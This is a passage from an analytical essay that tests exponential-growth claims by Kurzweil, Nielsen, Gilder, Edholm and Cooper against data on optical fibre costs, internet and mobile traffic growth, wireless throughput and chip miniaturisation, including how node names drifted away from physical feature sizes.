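Of the four quantities, price per bit is the closest to Kurzweil's price-performance and the hardest to track. Koh and Magee's series covers the long run, and Farmer and Lafond's table shows that the laser diodes that produce the light became 30% cheaper a year. There is less evidence for recent years because operators seldom publish what they pay for long-distance capacity. TeleGeography's *Building Tomorrow's Internet* (2026) states that new, very high-capacity undersea cables have lower unit costs than older ones, so costs are probably still falling, though the report doesn't establish how fast.

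There are reasons to expect costs to fall more slowly than in the past. Wavelength multiplexing made bits cheap because many streams shared one fibre and one set of amplifiers. Winzer points out in Optics & Photonics News' *Scaling optical fiber networks* (2015) that running whole systems side by side brings no such saving unless manufacturers can combine the parts. *Ultra-Wideband Transmission Systems From an Energy Perspective* (2026) calculates that using five wavelength bands instead of two would nearly triple the capacity of a 1,000-kilometre link but use 48% more energy per bit. Where operators have to lay new cable, construction can cost more than the transmission equipment.

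A lower retail price per unit of capacity does not necessarily mean a lower price per bit received. In 2022 Google Fiber, an American internet provider, announced a 5 Gbit/s connection for $125 a month and an 8 Gbit/s one for $150. The faster connection is a quarter cheaper per gigabit per second, but a household that upgrades without changing its internet use pays more for each bit it receives.

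### Testing Nielsen's law

The best-known rule about connection speeds comes from Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in the usability of websites. In 1998 he proposed that a high-end user's speed grows by 50% a year. He started with the 300 bit/s modem he had used in 1984. According to CircleID's *Nielsen’s Law of Internet Bandwidth*, he measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998 and 49% a year over the next decade. For 2026 the rule gives:

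300 bit/s × 1.5⁴² ≈ 7.5 Gbit/s

Google Fiber planned to start selling its 8 Gbit/s connection in early 2023, so the top of the market reached the predicted speed about three years early. This looks like a striking success for a forecast that starts from a 1984 modem.

The match with Nielsen's rule is less impressive on a closer look, because the speed of the fastest connection on sale did not follow the curve. Google Fiber's first customers had 1 Gbit/s in the early 2010s, when the rule predicted between 10 and 40 Mbit/s. The company's top speed then rose eightfold by 2023, about 20% a year. Nielsen's data points are the connections he used himself, including one of 58 Mbit/s in 2013. His series therefore depends on what he chose to buy and when, and the term "high-end user" is vague enough to fit several different curves.

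Typical users have far slower connections than Nielsen's rule implies. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla Ranks Internet Performance in the World’s Largest Cities* ranked Beijing first for fixed connections in September 2022, with a median of 239 Mbit/s. Nielsen's rule gives about 1.5 Gbit/s for that year. Future Timeline (2022) lists figures from the equipment maker Cisco, some of them forecasts, in which the world's average fixed connection speed rises from 45.9 Mbit/s in 2018 to 97.8 Mbit/s in 2022, or 21% a year. If Beijing's median had kept growing at that rate, it would be around 510 Mbit/s in 2026, a fifteenth of the rule's figure for that year.

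During the internet boom, the writer George Gilder made the bolder claim, known as Gilder's law, that bandwidth grows at least three times as fast as computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, bandwidth has to double every six months, or quadruple every year. Even at the height of the boom, the capacity of commercial fibre systems only doubled each year, and that pace didn't last.

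### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s, writers often claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former head of the American communications regulator, repeated a version of the claim in a book. Doubling every 100 days means growing more than twelvefold in a year and about 300,000-fold in five. In *Internet growth*, Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T Labs, put the actual rate at about 100% a year, which is 32-fold in five years. He still thought this rate was unprecedented.

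Odlyzko later explained on a network operators' mailing list that the faster figure came from two executives at UUNet, a large carrier. For most of the period they were talking about capacity, not traffic, and only about their own network. Other people repeated the figure as a fact about the whole internet.

Hardly anyone could check the claim, because public measurement had largely ended in 1995, when the American government retired the research network at the internet's core. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, thinks traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996, and then every 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. It shows how a sceptic could have tested the claim without traffic data. Six years of doubling every 90 days would multiply traffic by 16 million. Even 500 million people receiving 1.5 Mbit/s around the clock could not generate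 that much traffic, and most users at the time had slow modems that they used for about an hour a day.

Investors believed the high figures, and carriers built networks to match. A carrier that prepared for one year of doubling every 100 days had enough capacity for more than three and a half years of actual growth. By 2001 competition and slower growth in demand were reducing profits, and spending on networks collapsed. In *Internet growth myths*, a talk from the period, Odlyzko concluded that there was a glut of fibre and that traffic would take a long time to fill it.

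The glut shows in the record of transatlantic cables. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that their bandwidth grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001 and then stagnated for 15 years. AI Impacts warns that the page contains uncorrected errors, so the exact dates may be off. Even so, a trend line fitted to transatlantic capacity in 2001 would have reflected an investment bubble as well as technical progress.

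### Why traffic growth has slowed

Traffic has kept growing since, but by a smaller percentage. The research firm TeleGeography tracks the capacity of international internet links. Its results for different years appear in Cablefax's *Bad news good news for global internet capacity*, Data Centre Solutions' *Global Internet bandwidth rose by 28% in 2022, nearing 1 Pbps* and Brodsky's *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps* (2026). Physics Today's *Internet data growth faces larger bandwidth bottlenecks* (2016) gives a worldwide rate for traffic itself. Gaudiaut's *Internet Traffic Is Surging Worldwide* (2026) cites International Telecommunication Union data in which fixed-line traffic rises from about 3,100 exabytes in 2020 to 7,300 in 2025 (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes).

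| Period | Quantity | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1990s | Internet traffic | about 100% |
| 2008 | International internet capacity | 68% |
| 2012 | International internet capacity | 40% |
| 2016 | Internet traffic | 22% |
| 2022 | International internet capacity | 28% |
| 2020–2025 | Fixed-line traffic | 19% |
| 2026 | International internet capacity | 23% |

The doubling time of traffic has lengthened from about one year to about four. Growth in international capacity may have stopped slowing, since it has averaged 23% for the past four years. Operators are also adding more capacity than ever in absolute terms, and the amount they added in 2026 exceeds the world's total international capacity in 2018.

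One explanation is that the technology could not keep up. In 2015 Winzer compared growth rates across the industry. The speed of a single wavelength had risen about 20% a year, the capacity of routers (the machines that direct traffic) 40% to 60%, and North American traffic close to 60%. If traffic grows 60% a year and the capacity of the equipment that carries it grows 20%, the ratio of traffic to capacity grows about fourfold every five years. *From Scaling Disparities to Integrated Parallelism* (2017) warned of a gap of that size and forecast that networks would need systems carrying 1 Pbit/s by 2024.

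That need did not arise when predicted, because internet traffic grew much more slowly than 60% a year. In 2026 such speeds are still reached only in demonstrations. The forecast of a shortage was based on extrapolating growth in demand that was already slowing.

The other explanation is that people want less extra data each year once they have enough. LACNIC's *Bandwidth demand continues to grow at slower rates*, which uses TeleGeography's data, predicts that growth will slow as markets mature and reports that it already has in Europe. Africa's international capacity, by contrast, grew 35% a year between 2022 and 2026. Both continents can buy the same fibre and lasers, so a technological limit does not easily explain the difference. The timing also favours the demand explanation, because growth was already falling between 2008 and 2012, when coherent optics was raising the capacity of existing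 fibres.

The two causes are hard to separate completely, because cheaper data encourages people to invent new uses for it. If carriers had cut their costs faster, a service nobody has thought of might have filled the cables. AI could also change demand, and LACNIC's article allows that it might speed growth up or slow it down. TeleGeography's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts that international bandwidth use will grow 24% a year until 2035, but adds that nobody can isolate AI's share.

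Demand probably explains most of the slowdown so far, but the limits of fibre will matter more from now on. Operators can still add capacity by laying more fibre. Winzer reports that the world's installed length grew about 15% a year after 2000, which would almost keep pace with traffic growing at 19%. But the cost of capacity added this way falls only as fast as the cost of cables and construction.

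## Checking the record of wireless communication

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the power of wireless communication was doubling every 10 to 11 months. He didn't define "power", which matters because the measures radio engineers use have grown at very different rates. Since about 1980, some have taken just over a year to double and others four or five years.

Radio is also constrained because all the transmitters in an area have to share one spectrum, whereas an operator who needs more capacity between two cities can lay another fibre.

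### Three measures of progress

Amaya and Magee collected the peak performance of wireless systems from Marconi's telegraph of 1895 to the Wi-Fi and mobile standards expected in 2009. They used three functional performance metrics. Throughput is the speed of a single link in bits per second. Spectral efficiency is the number of bits per second a link carries per hertz of spectrum. Coverage density is the number of bits per second available per square metre of ground, assuming the system has 10 MHz of spectrum.

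They then fitted exponential curves to the record-setting systems. The fitted yearly rates are 15.5% for spectral efficiency, 33% for coverage density and, for throughput, 5% until 1979 and 51% afterwards. These are log rates, like those in Farmer and Lafond's cost table, so ordinary yearly growth is somewhat higher. For example, a log rate of 51% means growth of 67% a year. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the log rate.

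A fourth measure comes from Martin Cooper, who invented the handheld mobile phone. According to MobilityTechZone's *Cooper's Law of Spectral Efficiency* (2015), the number of simultaneous conversations that all the useful radio spectrum can carry over a given area has doubled every 30 months since 1895.

| Measure | Period | Log rate | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 1895–1979 | 0.05 | 13 years | 1.7-fold |
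| Spectral efficiency | 1901–2009 | 0.155 | 4.5 years | 4.7-fold |
| Cooper's law | since 1895 | 0.28 | 2.5 years | 16-fold |
| Coverage density | 1901–2009 | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 28-fold |
| Throughput | 1979–2009 | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 170-fold |
| Kurzweil's "power" | as of 2001 | 0.76–0.83 | 10–11 months | 1,900- to 4,100-fold |

None of the measured rates is as high as Kurzweil's. Throughput after 1979 comes closest, but its growth over a decade would still fall short of what his rate implies by a factor of at least 11.

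Writers use the name "Cooper's law" for more than one measure. In *Are We Approaching the Fundamental Limits of Wireless Network Densification?*, Andrews, Zhang and colleagues (2015) apply it to the speed of a single link, which they say has doubled about every two years since the first mobile phones.

The curve for spectral efficiency fits its data best over the whole period, with an R² (the share of the variation that the curve accounts for) of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for coverage density. A single curve for throughput has an R² of only 0.65, so Amaya and Magee split that series in two.

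Coverage density needs the most caution. The first point is Marconi's transatlantic signal of 1901, which counts as covering a circle 3,500 km in radius. The most recent points include Wi-Fi networks with a range of 100 metres or less. The shorter range alone increases coverage density more than a billionfold, although a Wi-Fi router can't transmit across an ocean.

None of these measures includes cost, because Amaya and Magee could not obtain the data. The series therefore can't show price-performance, the quantity that matters most in Kurzweil's argument. For example, an operator that doubles the number of masts in a city raises wireless capacity there but also has to pay for the masts.

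### Where the extra capacity came from

Doubling every 30 months gives a millionfold increase in 50 years. Chandrasekhar, Andrews and Gatherer (2008), in *Femtocell Networks*, divide the increase since 1957 into four factors:

25 (more spectrum) × 5 (narrower slices of spectrum) × 5 (better modulation) × 1,600 (smaller cells) = 1,000,000

Modulation is the way a radio signal encodes bits, and a cell is the area that one base station serves. Smaller cells account for nearly 11 of the 20 doublings. *PHY Research Is Sick but Curable* (2019) similarly attributes a factor of 1,600 to denser base stations, 30 to spectrum and at most 10 to communication theory, but describes this split as speculation.

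Smaller cells help because base stations that are far enough apart can use the same frequencies without interfering with each other. If an operator cuts the radius of every cell to a fortieth, 1,600 cells fit in the area that one used to cover, and each can reuse the spectrum.

Stations can at first be placed closer together without interference making reception worse, as Andrews and colleagues show using a grid of square cells. A user at the corner of a cell receives the wanted signal from one station and interference from the others. Halving the width of every cell halves the user's distance to every station, so the wanted signal and the interference get stronger by the same factor. Reception is as clear as before, and four times as many stations share the same users.

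This result assumes that radio waves weaken with distance at the same rate everywhere. They weaken more slowly close to a transmitter, where there are fewer obstacles in the way. As cells shrink, more interfering stations come within this range, and interference grows faster than the signal. In one of Andrews and colleagues' models, reception starts to deteriorate at 10 to 20 base stations per square kilometre, which is not especially dense for a city. Beyond that point, doubling the number of stations no longer doubles capacity.

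The other factors have limits too. As in fibre, a stronger signal adds little capacity, so operators want more spectrum. Most of what remains is at high frequencies. Ciblat and Sibille (2020), in *The physical layer*, calculate that moving from 900 MHz to 28 GHz cuts the received signal almost a thousandfold. Directional antennas can recover much of this loss, but walls and buildings also block high frequencies more than low ones.

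Better error-correcting codes can do little more to increase the data rate of a single link. Ciblat and Sibille report that codes developed in the 1990s brought single links very close to the Shannon limit once manufacturers adopted them in the following decade. Using several antennas at both the transmitter and the receiver offers a way around that limit. Radio waves bounce off walls and other objects, so the antennas can send different data along different paths on the same frequency. The gain depends on having enough distinct paths and on fitting more antennas into each device.

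### Why throughput took off around 1979

Amaya and Magee attribute the jump from 5% to 51% to the cellular idea, which operators first put into service in the late 1970s. The data table in Amaya (2008), in *A Functional Approach for Studying Technological Progress*, the thesis behind the paper, allows a closer look. The American mobile phone system of 1983 has a throughput of 9.6 kbit/s in a channel 30 kHz wide. The Wi-Fi standard 802.11n, from 2009, reaches 600 Mbit/s in a channel 40 MHz wide. That is a 62,500-fold increase:

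47 (spectral efficiency) × 1,333 (channel width) ≈ 62,500

About two-thirds of the doublings therefore came from giving each link a wider slice of the spectrum. Short-range systems can use wide channels because only a few neighbours compete for the same frequencies, so the cellular idea contributed indirectly. But channels cannot keep widening at that pace. Andrews and colleagues put the spectrum available in 2015 at roughly 500 MHz for mobile networks and the same for Wi-Fi, hardly more than in 2000. Three doublings would widen a 40 MHz channel to 320 MHz, most of either allocation.

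Amaya's way of counting speech also exaggerates the break. For early telephones he assumed 13 bits per word and 2.7 words per second, which gives the first public mobile telephone service, from 1946, a throughput of 35 bit/s. He doubled this for its 1962 successor because both people could talk at once. The 1983 system also carried ordinary analogue calls, but he listed a data rate for it. This makes it look about 270 times faster than the 1946 service, although callers would not have noticed an improvement on that scale.

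The break remains despite this objection, because throughput still doubled every 1.6 years when measured only from 1983 to 2009. The earlier rate is much less certain because it rests on four record points over 84 years, three of them converted from words.

### Peak speeds and ordinary speeds

All these figures are the highest each standard allows, and Amaya warns that ordinary performance can be much lower. His notes give two examples. EDGE, a mobile data standard from 2003, reached its peak of 474 kbit/s only within 1.3 km of a base station whose cell extended about 6.5 km, which is 4% of the cell's area. WiMAX had a maximum range of 50 km but reached its top speed of 70 Mbit/s only within about one kilometre.

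In 2004 the fastest mobile standard in Amaya's table had a peak speed of 2.4 Mbit/s. IEEE Spectrum's *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth*, published that July, put the speed that mobile networks actually delivered at 100 kbit/s, a twenty-fourth of that peak. At the growth rate of the time, a 24-fold increase would take about six years.

A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but the gap can widen. Andrews and colleagues estimate that LTE, the main 4G standard, used spectrum only about twice as efficiently as the 3G standard HSPA, a much smaller improvement than people believed. They also attribute most of the advertised gains of newer Wi-Fi versions to wider channels and optional modes that seldom work in practice.

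### Edholm's law

Edholm's law is named after Phil Edholm, then chief technology officer of the equipment maker Nortel. It divides connections into wireless ones that work on the move, "nomadic" ones such as Wi-Fi that people use in one place at a time, and fixed ones such as an office network. According to the law, all three get faster on similar exponential curves, separated by a predictable lag. IEEE Spectrum gave these figures:

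| Connection | About 1999 | 2004 | Forecast for about 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 5–10 kbit/s | 100 kbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
| Nomadic | 30–56 kbit/s | 1–2 Mbit/s | 10 Mbit/s |
| Office network | 10 Mbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s |

The past figures don't fit the law very well. Office networks became ten times faster between 1999 and 2004, while nomadic connections became at least 18 times faster as people gave up dial-up modems. The forecast uses a tenfold rise in speed for all three types of connection.

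The mobile forecast was probably about right. The two fastest 3G standards in Amaya's table for 2007 have peaks of 14.4 and 42 Mbit/s. If ordinary speeds were still a twenty-fourth of the peak, users would have had between 0.6 and 1.8 Mbit/s. The Wi-Fi forecast is harder to judge. Wi-Fi had been capable of 54 Mbit/s since 1999, so a home user's speed depended on the broadband line behind the router. Gigabit office links were the safest prediction because the equipment was already on sale.

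IEEE Spectrum also noted that the mobile and nomadic lines would meet around 2030. This is hard to reconcile with the law, because lines separated by a constant lag never meet. In some homes the two kinds of connection have already merged, because fixed wireless connections bring broadband into the building over the mobile network. The Wi-Fi inside can then deliver internet data no faster than the mobile link does. Ericsson (2026), which makes network equipment, expects 210 million fixed wireless connections by the end of 2026.

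The same article contains a miscalculated doubling time, an easy mistake to make with exponential trends. Hossein Eslambolchi, then president of AT&T Labs, said that data rates doubled every 18 months, exactly as in Moore's law. The evidence was a thousandfold rise in the speed of home connections, from 1,200 bit/s in 1980 to just over 1 Mbit/s in 2001. But a thousandfold rise is ten doublings, which over 21 years is one every 2.1 years. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a 16,000-fold rise, to about 20 Mbit/s.

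### The forecast for 2015

Amaya and Magee extended their curves to about 2015, when they expected a throughput of 10 Gbit/s and a spectral efficiency of 30 bit/s per hertz. Both forecasts did well against the Wi-Fi standard 802.11ac, completed in 2013, which allows 6.9 Gbit/s in a 160 MHz channel, or 43 bit/s per hertz. But reaching that speed takes eight antennas at each end, which hardly any phone or laptop has.

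They chose not to extrapolate the trend in coverage density, because cells can't usefully shrink below human scale. Amaya pointed out that Wi-Fi cells were already down to about 30 metres and that the growth rate of coverage density might soon fall. Like Moore in 1975, he reached this view by asking what had driven the trend and how much further that driver could go.

The throughput curve fails when extended to the present. It gives several terabits per second on a single link for 2026, and no wireless standard in use comes close. The official 5G requirements set a peak of 20 Gbit/s and a normal speed of 100 Mbit/s for users in dense cities. Le Maistre's *KT, Samsung push the 6G boundaries* describes a 2026 field test for 6G in which a prototype base station sent 3 Gbit/s to one user over eight simultaneous streams. That is less than a third of the speed the curve gives for 2015, although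 a high speed is harder to reach in an outdoor test than to specify as a maximum on paper.

The requirements for 6G cover more than speed. According to InfoCom's *Η ITU καθορίζει τις τεχνικές απαιτήσεις για το πρότυπο 6G* (2026), experts at the International Telecommunication Union agreed in February on a draft with 20 performance requirements, seven of them new. The intended uses include AI and sensing, in which the network also detects objects around it. If speeds stall, someone charting wireless progress could easily switch to one of these newer measures.

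### Is demand for mobile data levelling off?

Growth in mobile traffic has slowed, much as it has for fixed traffic. *Mobile data traffic* (2025), from the Swiss regulator ComCom, shows worldwide growth falling from nearly 100% in 2018 to between 20% and 25% in 2024. IEEE ComSoc's *Highlights of Ericsson’s Mobility Report* (2025) puts growth at 20% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Growth then rose slightly, to 23% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* (2026). The rate for the third quarter was 22%.

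William Webb, a telecoms engineer formerly at the British regulator Ofcom, argues in *The End of Telecoms History* (2025) that data use follows an S-curve and that demand for more is running out. Video makes up most of the traffic, people have only so many hours to watch it, and better compression keeps reducing the data that each hour needs. Restarting growth would take a new use that needs as much data as about an hour of video per person per day. At 1.5 Mbit/s, above which viewers notice little improvement, that is 20 GB a month, compared with the roughly 25 GB that the average smartphone uses now.

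Some national figures support this. In Britain, growth in mobile data fell from 24.6% in late 2020 to 7.7% in late 2024, according to Cerillion's *Are we really at the end of telecoms history*. But Webb acknowledges that Australia hasn't followed the pattern.

Webb also put a date on the plateau, which makes the argument testable. A book he published in 2016 forecast that demand would level off by 2027, as Rakuten Symphony's *The End of Telecoms History* (2025) recounts. Webb (2017) fitted a straight line to the yearly growth rate:

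growth = 79.35% − 5.2% × n

If n is 1 for 2013, the line predicts growth of 6.6% in 2026 and zero in 2028. Actual growth in 2026 is more than three times the predicted rate. Growth has slowed, as forecast, but less quickly than the line predicted. Webb still holds the general view, and told Haas, in *Are regulators prepared for the “end of telecoms history”?*, that traffic would flatten well before 2030.

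Many people in the industry dispute this, as Holmes notes in a review of Webb's more recent book. Wood (2026) replies most directly in *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, finding that traffic growth rose in many countries in the second half of 2025 and apparently continued to rise into 2026, and that AI was not the cause. Ericsson's figures support the last point. At one operator it studied, generative AI's share of mobile traffic grew fivefold in 18 months but reached only 0.31%.

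The recent rise doesn't refute Webb's account of how much video people will watch, because the traffic totals include fixed wireless broadband. A household that replaces its cable connection with a 5G router adds to mobile traffic even if it uses no more data. Ericsson's forecasts imply that such connections already carry roughly 30% of the total, and Fierce Network's *Ericsson predicts more FWA, uplink traffic as network demand transforms* (2026) says they will be a major influence on future growth.

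Ericsson expects total traffic to multiply by 2.4 by 2032, or about 16% a year. Ericsson sells network equipment, so it has an interest in high forecasts, but even its forecast shows growth continuing to slow. The dispute is mostly about how soon growth will stop, and Webb used to be more cautious about that. Webb's *Response to the Ofcom Mobile Spectrum Demand Discussion*, written when demand was growing 40% a year, says that growth would eventually slow but that the timing was very difficult to predict.

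## Checking the record of miniaturisation

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, so a device's length, width and height would each fall to less than a fifth. He applied this rate to mechanical devices as well as electronic ones, and on that basis expected robots the size of blood cells by about 2030. Chips have a long and detailed record to test this against, but the record for machines is much thinner and looks quite different.

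### What a factor of 5.6 means

At this rate, the time a length takes to halve is:

10 years × ln 2 / ln 5.6 ≈ 4.0 years

The number of components that fit in a given area is inversely proportional to the square of their length. If lengths shrink by a factor of 5.6 per decade, density rises about 31-fold. This almost exactly matches the 1975 form of Moore's law, in which density doubles every two years and lengths therefore shrink by a factor of (√2)⁵, or 5.66, per decade. For chips, then, charts of shrinking parts and rising component counts largely show the same progress, and they shouldn't count as two examples of exponential improvement.

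Kurzweil gave differing accounts of the rate of miniaturisation. He told the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that it had been "very consistent over many decades", but a year later his essay called the shrinkage double exponential, meaning that the rate was increasing. By 2005 he had lowered the factor to about four, and Kurzweil (2006) raised it to about five.

The history of chips fits the lowest figure best. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had features about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Its chips of 2001 belonged to the 130-nanometre generation (a nanometre is a thousandth of a micrometre). That is a 77-fold reduction in 30 years, or 4.3-fold per decade. A rate of 5.6 per decade would have given a 176-fold reduction. In Moore's 1975 breakdown, finer lines had raised density only 32-fold in 16 years, so lengths were then shrinking about threefold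 per decade.

### How generation names lost touch with physical sizes

Starting from 130 nm in 2001, Kurzweil's factor gives 23 nm for 2011, 4 nm for 2021 and 0.7 nm for 2031. The last figure is about three times the distance between neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal. These projections closely match the names that chipmakers give their generations. "22 nm" chips went on sale in 2012 and "5 nm" chips in 2020, and the Belgian research centre imec expects a "1 nm" generation around 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

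The wires and gates on the chips themselves have shrunk much less. Engineers measure them by pitch, the distance from the centre of one wire or gate to the centre of the next. Half the wire pitch is roughly the width of a wire.

| Year | Kurzweil's factor, from 130 nm | Generation name | Half the tightest wire pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 130 nm | 130 nm | about 150 nm |
| 2011–12 | 23 nm | 22 nm | about 40 nm |
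| 2020–21 | 4 nm | 5 nm | 15–18 nm |
| 2031 | 0.7 nm | 1 nm | 9–10 nm (planned) |

The 2020 figure is a range because two editions of the industry roadmap published by the engineers' association IEEE give different figures. The planned figure for 2031 comes from *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won’t Arrive Till 2034*, in which Mujtaba summarises imec's plans for wiring. The half-pitch shrank by a factor of about three per decade between 2001 and 2020, and by 2031 it should be about 13 times larger than Kurzweil's factor implies.

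Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, summarises the roadmap's account of how generation names stopped matching physical dimensions. The roadmap named generations after half the tightest wire pitch, which was once about equal to a transistor's gate length. In the 1990s, under pressure from marketing, companies began to use the average of the two. Some later used only the gate length, which was shrinking faster. Eventually, according to the roadmap, the name became "70% of whatever the name of the node of the previous generation was". All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the complete break between names and dimensions to the 22 and 28 nm generations.

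If a new generation arrives every two years and the number in its name is always 0.7 times the last, that number shrinks by a factor of (1/0.7)⁵, or 5.9, per decade. The naming rule therefore reproduces Kurzweil's trend however much the features on the chip shrink. A chart of "feature size" that runs past about 2010 may be plotting these names rather than measured lengths.

### Dennard scaling and why it ended

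For about three decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy. *Moore's law*, an archived Wikipedia article, credits Robert Dennard of IBM with working out the rule in 1974. Suppose that engineers divide every length in a transistor, and its operating voltage, by the same number k:

1. The transistor's area falls by k².
2. Its capacitance, the charge it holds per volt, falls by k.
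3. It switches k times faster.
4. The energy of each switch, which is proportional to capacitance × voltage², falls by k³.
5. Its power (energy per switch × switches per second) falls by k³ / k = k².

Under Dennard's rule, a transistor's power falls as fast as its area when it shrinks, so a square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. Shrinking the transistors' dimensions by a factor of √2 fits twice as many on a chip of the same size, each running 41% faster, with the same total power. This multiplies the chip's computing capacity by about 2.8. In Kurzweil's essay, circuits run twice as fast each time their number doubles, which gives a fourfold gain, more than Dennard's rule allows.

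Voltage was the weak point, because chipmakers could not lower it much below one volt. A transistor leaks a little current when it is off, and this leakage grows about tenfold each time engineers lower the voltage at which it switches on by a tenth of a volt or less. By the early 2000s, the insulating layer under the gate was only a few atoms thick, and electrons were passing straight through it. If lengths keep shrinking but the voltage stays the same, step 4 yields a saving of only k. Each transistor then uses as much power as before, but k² times as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation.

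IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) says that processors hit this limit in the mid-2000s, although their transistors could have run at tens of gigahertz. The limit explains why clock speeds stalled and chipmakers began putting several processors on each chip.

Shrinking transistors still saves energy, but much less than it used to. Under Dennard's rule, each generation cut the energy per switch by 65%. IEEE's *More Moore* (2020), the roadmap's chapter on logic and memory, projected cuts averaging 11%, and projected that clock speed would fall from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 2.9 GHz in 2034. A chart of transistor sizes therefore doesn't show that a given reduction in size has brought less benefit since about 2005.

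### How density kept rising

A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel. Shorter channels leak more current, so engineers have changed the transistor's shape to give the gate more control. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) describes three successive designs. In the old flat design, the gate lay across the top of the channel. From around the 14 nm generation, the channel became an upright fin with the gate on three sides. In the newest chips, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, called nanosheets, completely surrounded by the gate.

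After that, imec expects manufacturers to stack the two kinds of transistor that every logic circuit needs, one on top of the other. Semiconductor Digest says this essentially doubles density, while Mujtaba reports a gain of 1.6 to 1.8 times. Stacking is far from ready for production, because a processor needs practically all of its billions of transistors to work. In imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from September 2026, an improved process raised the share of lower transistors that survive manufacture from 45% to 85%.

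Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over when flat ones reached their limit, and in flash memory they did. IEEE reports that manufacturers were producing flash with 96 layers of cells by 2020. With stacking, the individual cells could even become larger. But flash is a favourable case, because one etching step can cut through many layers at once and most cells are idle at any moment. Logic circuits need more separate work for each layer, and all the layers give off heat within the same footprint. The number of layers would also have to keep multiplying to sustain an exponential trend. Matching Moore's law for ten years by stacking alone would take 32 times as many layers.

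Chiplets are separate small chips that a manufacturer joins in one package. They let a product contain more silicon than a single chip can hold, and they let the manufacturer use the most expensive process only for the parts that benefit from it. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* anticipates systems with a trillion transistors by 2030. That total would be weak evidence of miniaturisation, because a package can reach it by being bigger.

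### Density, memory cells and cost

Intel's Pentium 4 of January 2002, a 130 nm design, had 55 million transistors on 146 mm², while Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has 80 billion on 814 mm². Transistors per square millimetre therefore rose about 260-fold in 20 years, doubling every two and a half years. That is equivalent to every length shrinking by a factor of four per decade, the figure Kurzweil gave in 2005. Since the wires shrank only about threefold per decade, better layouts and taller, narrower structures must have produced a good part of the gain.

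Estimates for TSMC's 2 nm process, the newest from the largest contract chipmaker, put its densest logic at around 310 million transistors per square millimetre. Whole chips are less dense because they also contain memory and external connections.

Memory has shrunk less than logic. Processors keep the data they are working on in a fast memory called SRAM, which uses six transistors per bit. Intel's SRAM cell took up about 2 µm² in 2001. Mujtaba gives 0.023 to 0.025 µm² for 2018, so the area halved about every 2.7 years. The shrinking then nearly stopped. TSMC's cell measured 0.021 µm² in the 5 nm generation of 2020 and was no smaller in the main version of its 3 nm process three years later. The 2 nm generation improved memory density by only about a tenth.

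The price of a transistor fell 39% a year in Farmer and Lafond's cost data. IEEE's target for 2020 onwards was to cut the cost of the same number of transistors by 15% with each generation, which takes two to three years. That is only 5% to 8% a year, which halves the cost in roughly 9 to 13 years.

Even this may be optimistic for the latest step. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but trade reports have put a 3 nm wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) at around $20,000 and a 2 nm wafer at around $30,000. If those prices and TSMC's advertised density gain of about 15% are right, each transistor costs about 30% more than in the generation before. Customers may still be willing to pay this because the new transistors use less energy. But Moore's law was so powerful because smaller transistors were automatically cheaper, and that no longer holds reliably.

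### The roadmap to 2038

Designers assemble logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks of transistors. Multiplying the gate pitch by the height of a cell gives its basic unit of area, which is a fair guide to density. Tom's Hardware reports the figures in imec's 2026 roadmap, and the last column follows from them:

| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
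| 2 nm | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,340 nm² |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,180 nm² |
| 1 nm | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,120 nm² |
| 0.7 nm | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| 0.5 nm | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,690 nm² |
| 0.3 nm | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

The unit of area shrinks by a factor of 3.2 in twelve years, so density doubles about every seven years. Doubling every two years would increase density 64-fold over the same period, and the node names would imply an increase of about 44-fold if they were read as lengths. Most of the planned gain comes from shorter cells, including those with stacked transistors, and very little comes from moving the gates closer together.

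This measure leaves out some improvements in layout, so actual density could grow faster. SemiWiki describes a ten-year projection, made for an industry conference in 2024, of up to about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre. That is nearly five times the figure for TSMC's 2 nm process and would mean density doubling roughly every four years.

Roadmap forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, published by Design & Reuse, reported that an earlier edition of the IEEE roadmap expected gate pitch to keep falling until it reached 24 nm. Gate pitch is now about twice that, and imec does not expect it to fall below 39 nm by 2038. *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, an older imec presentation by Samavedam, had aimed for 36 to 40 nm by the 0.7 nm generation. But CMOS, the standard chip technology, is still in use and still improving, despite the headline's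 claim that it would end around 2024. Forecasts of specific dimensions were less accurate than the general expectation that engineers would find some way to fit more onto a chip.

### Why machines don't shrink like circuits

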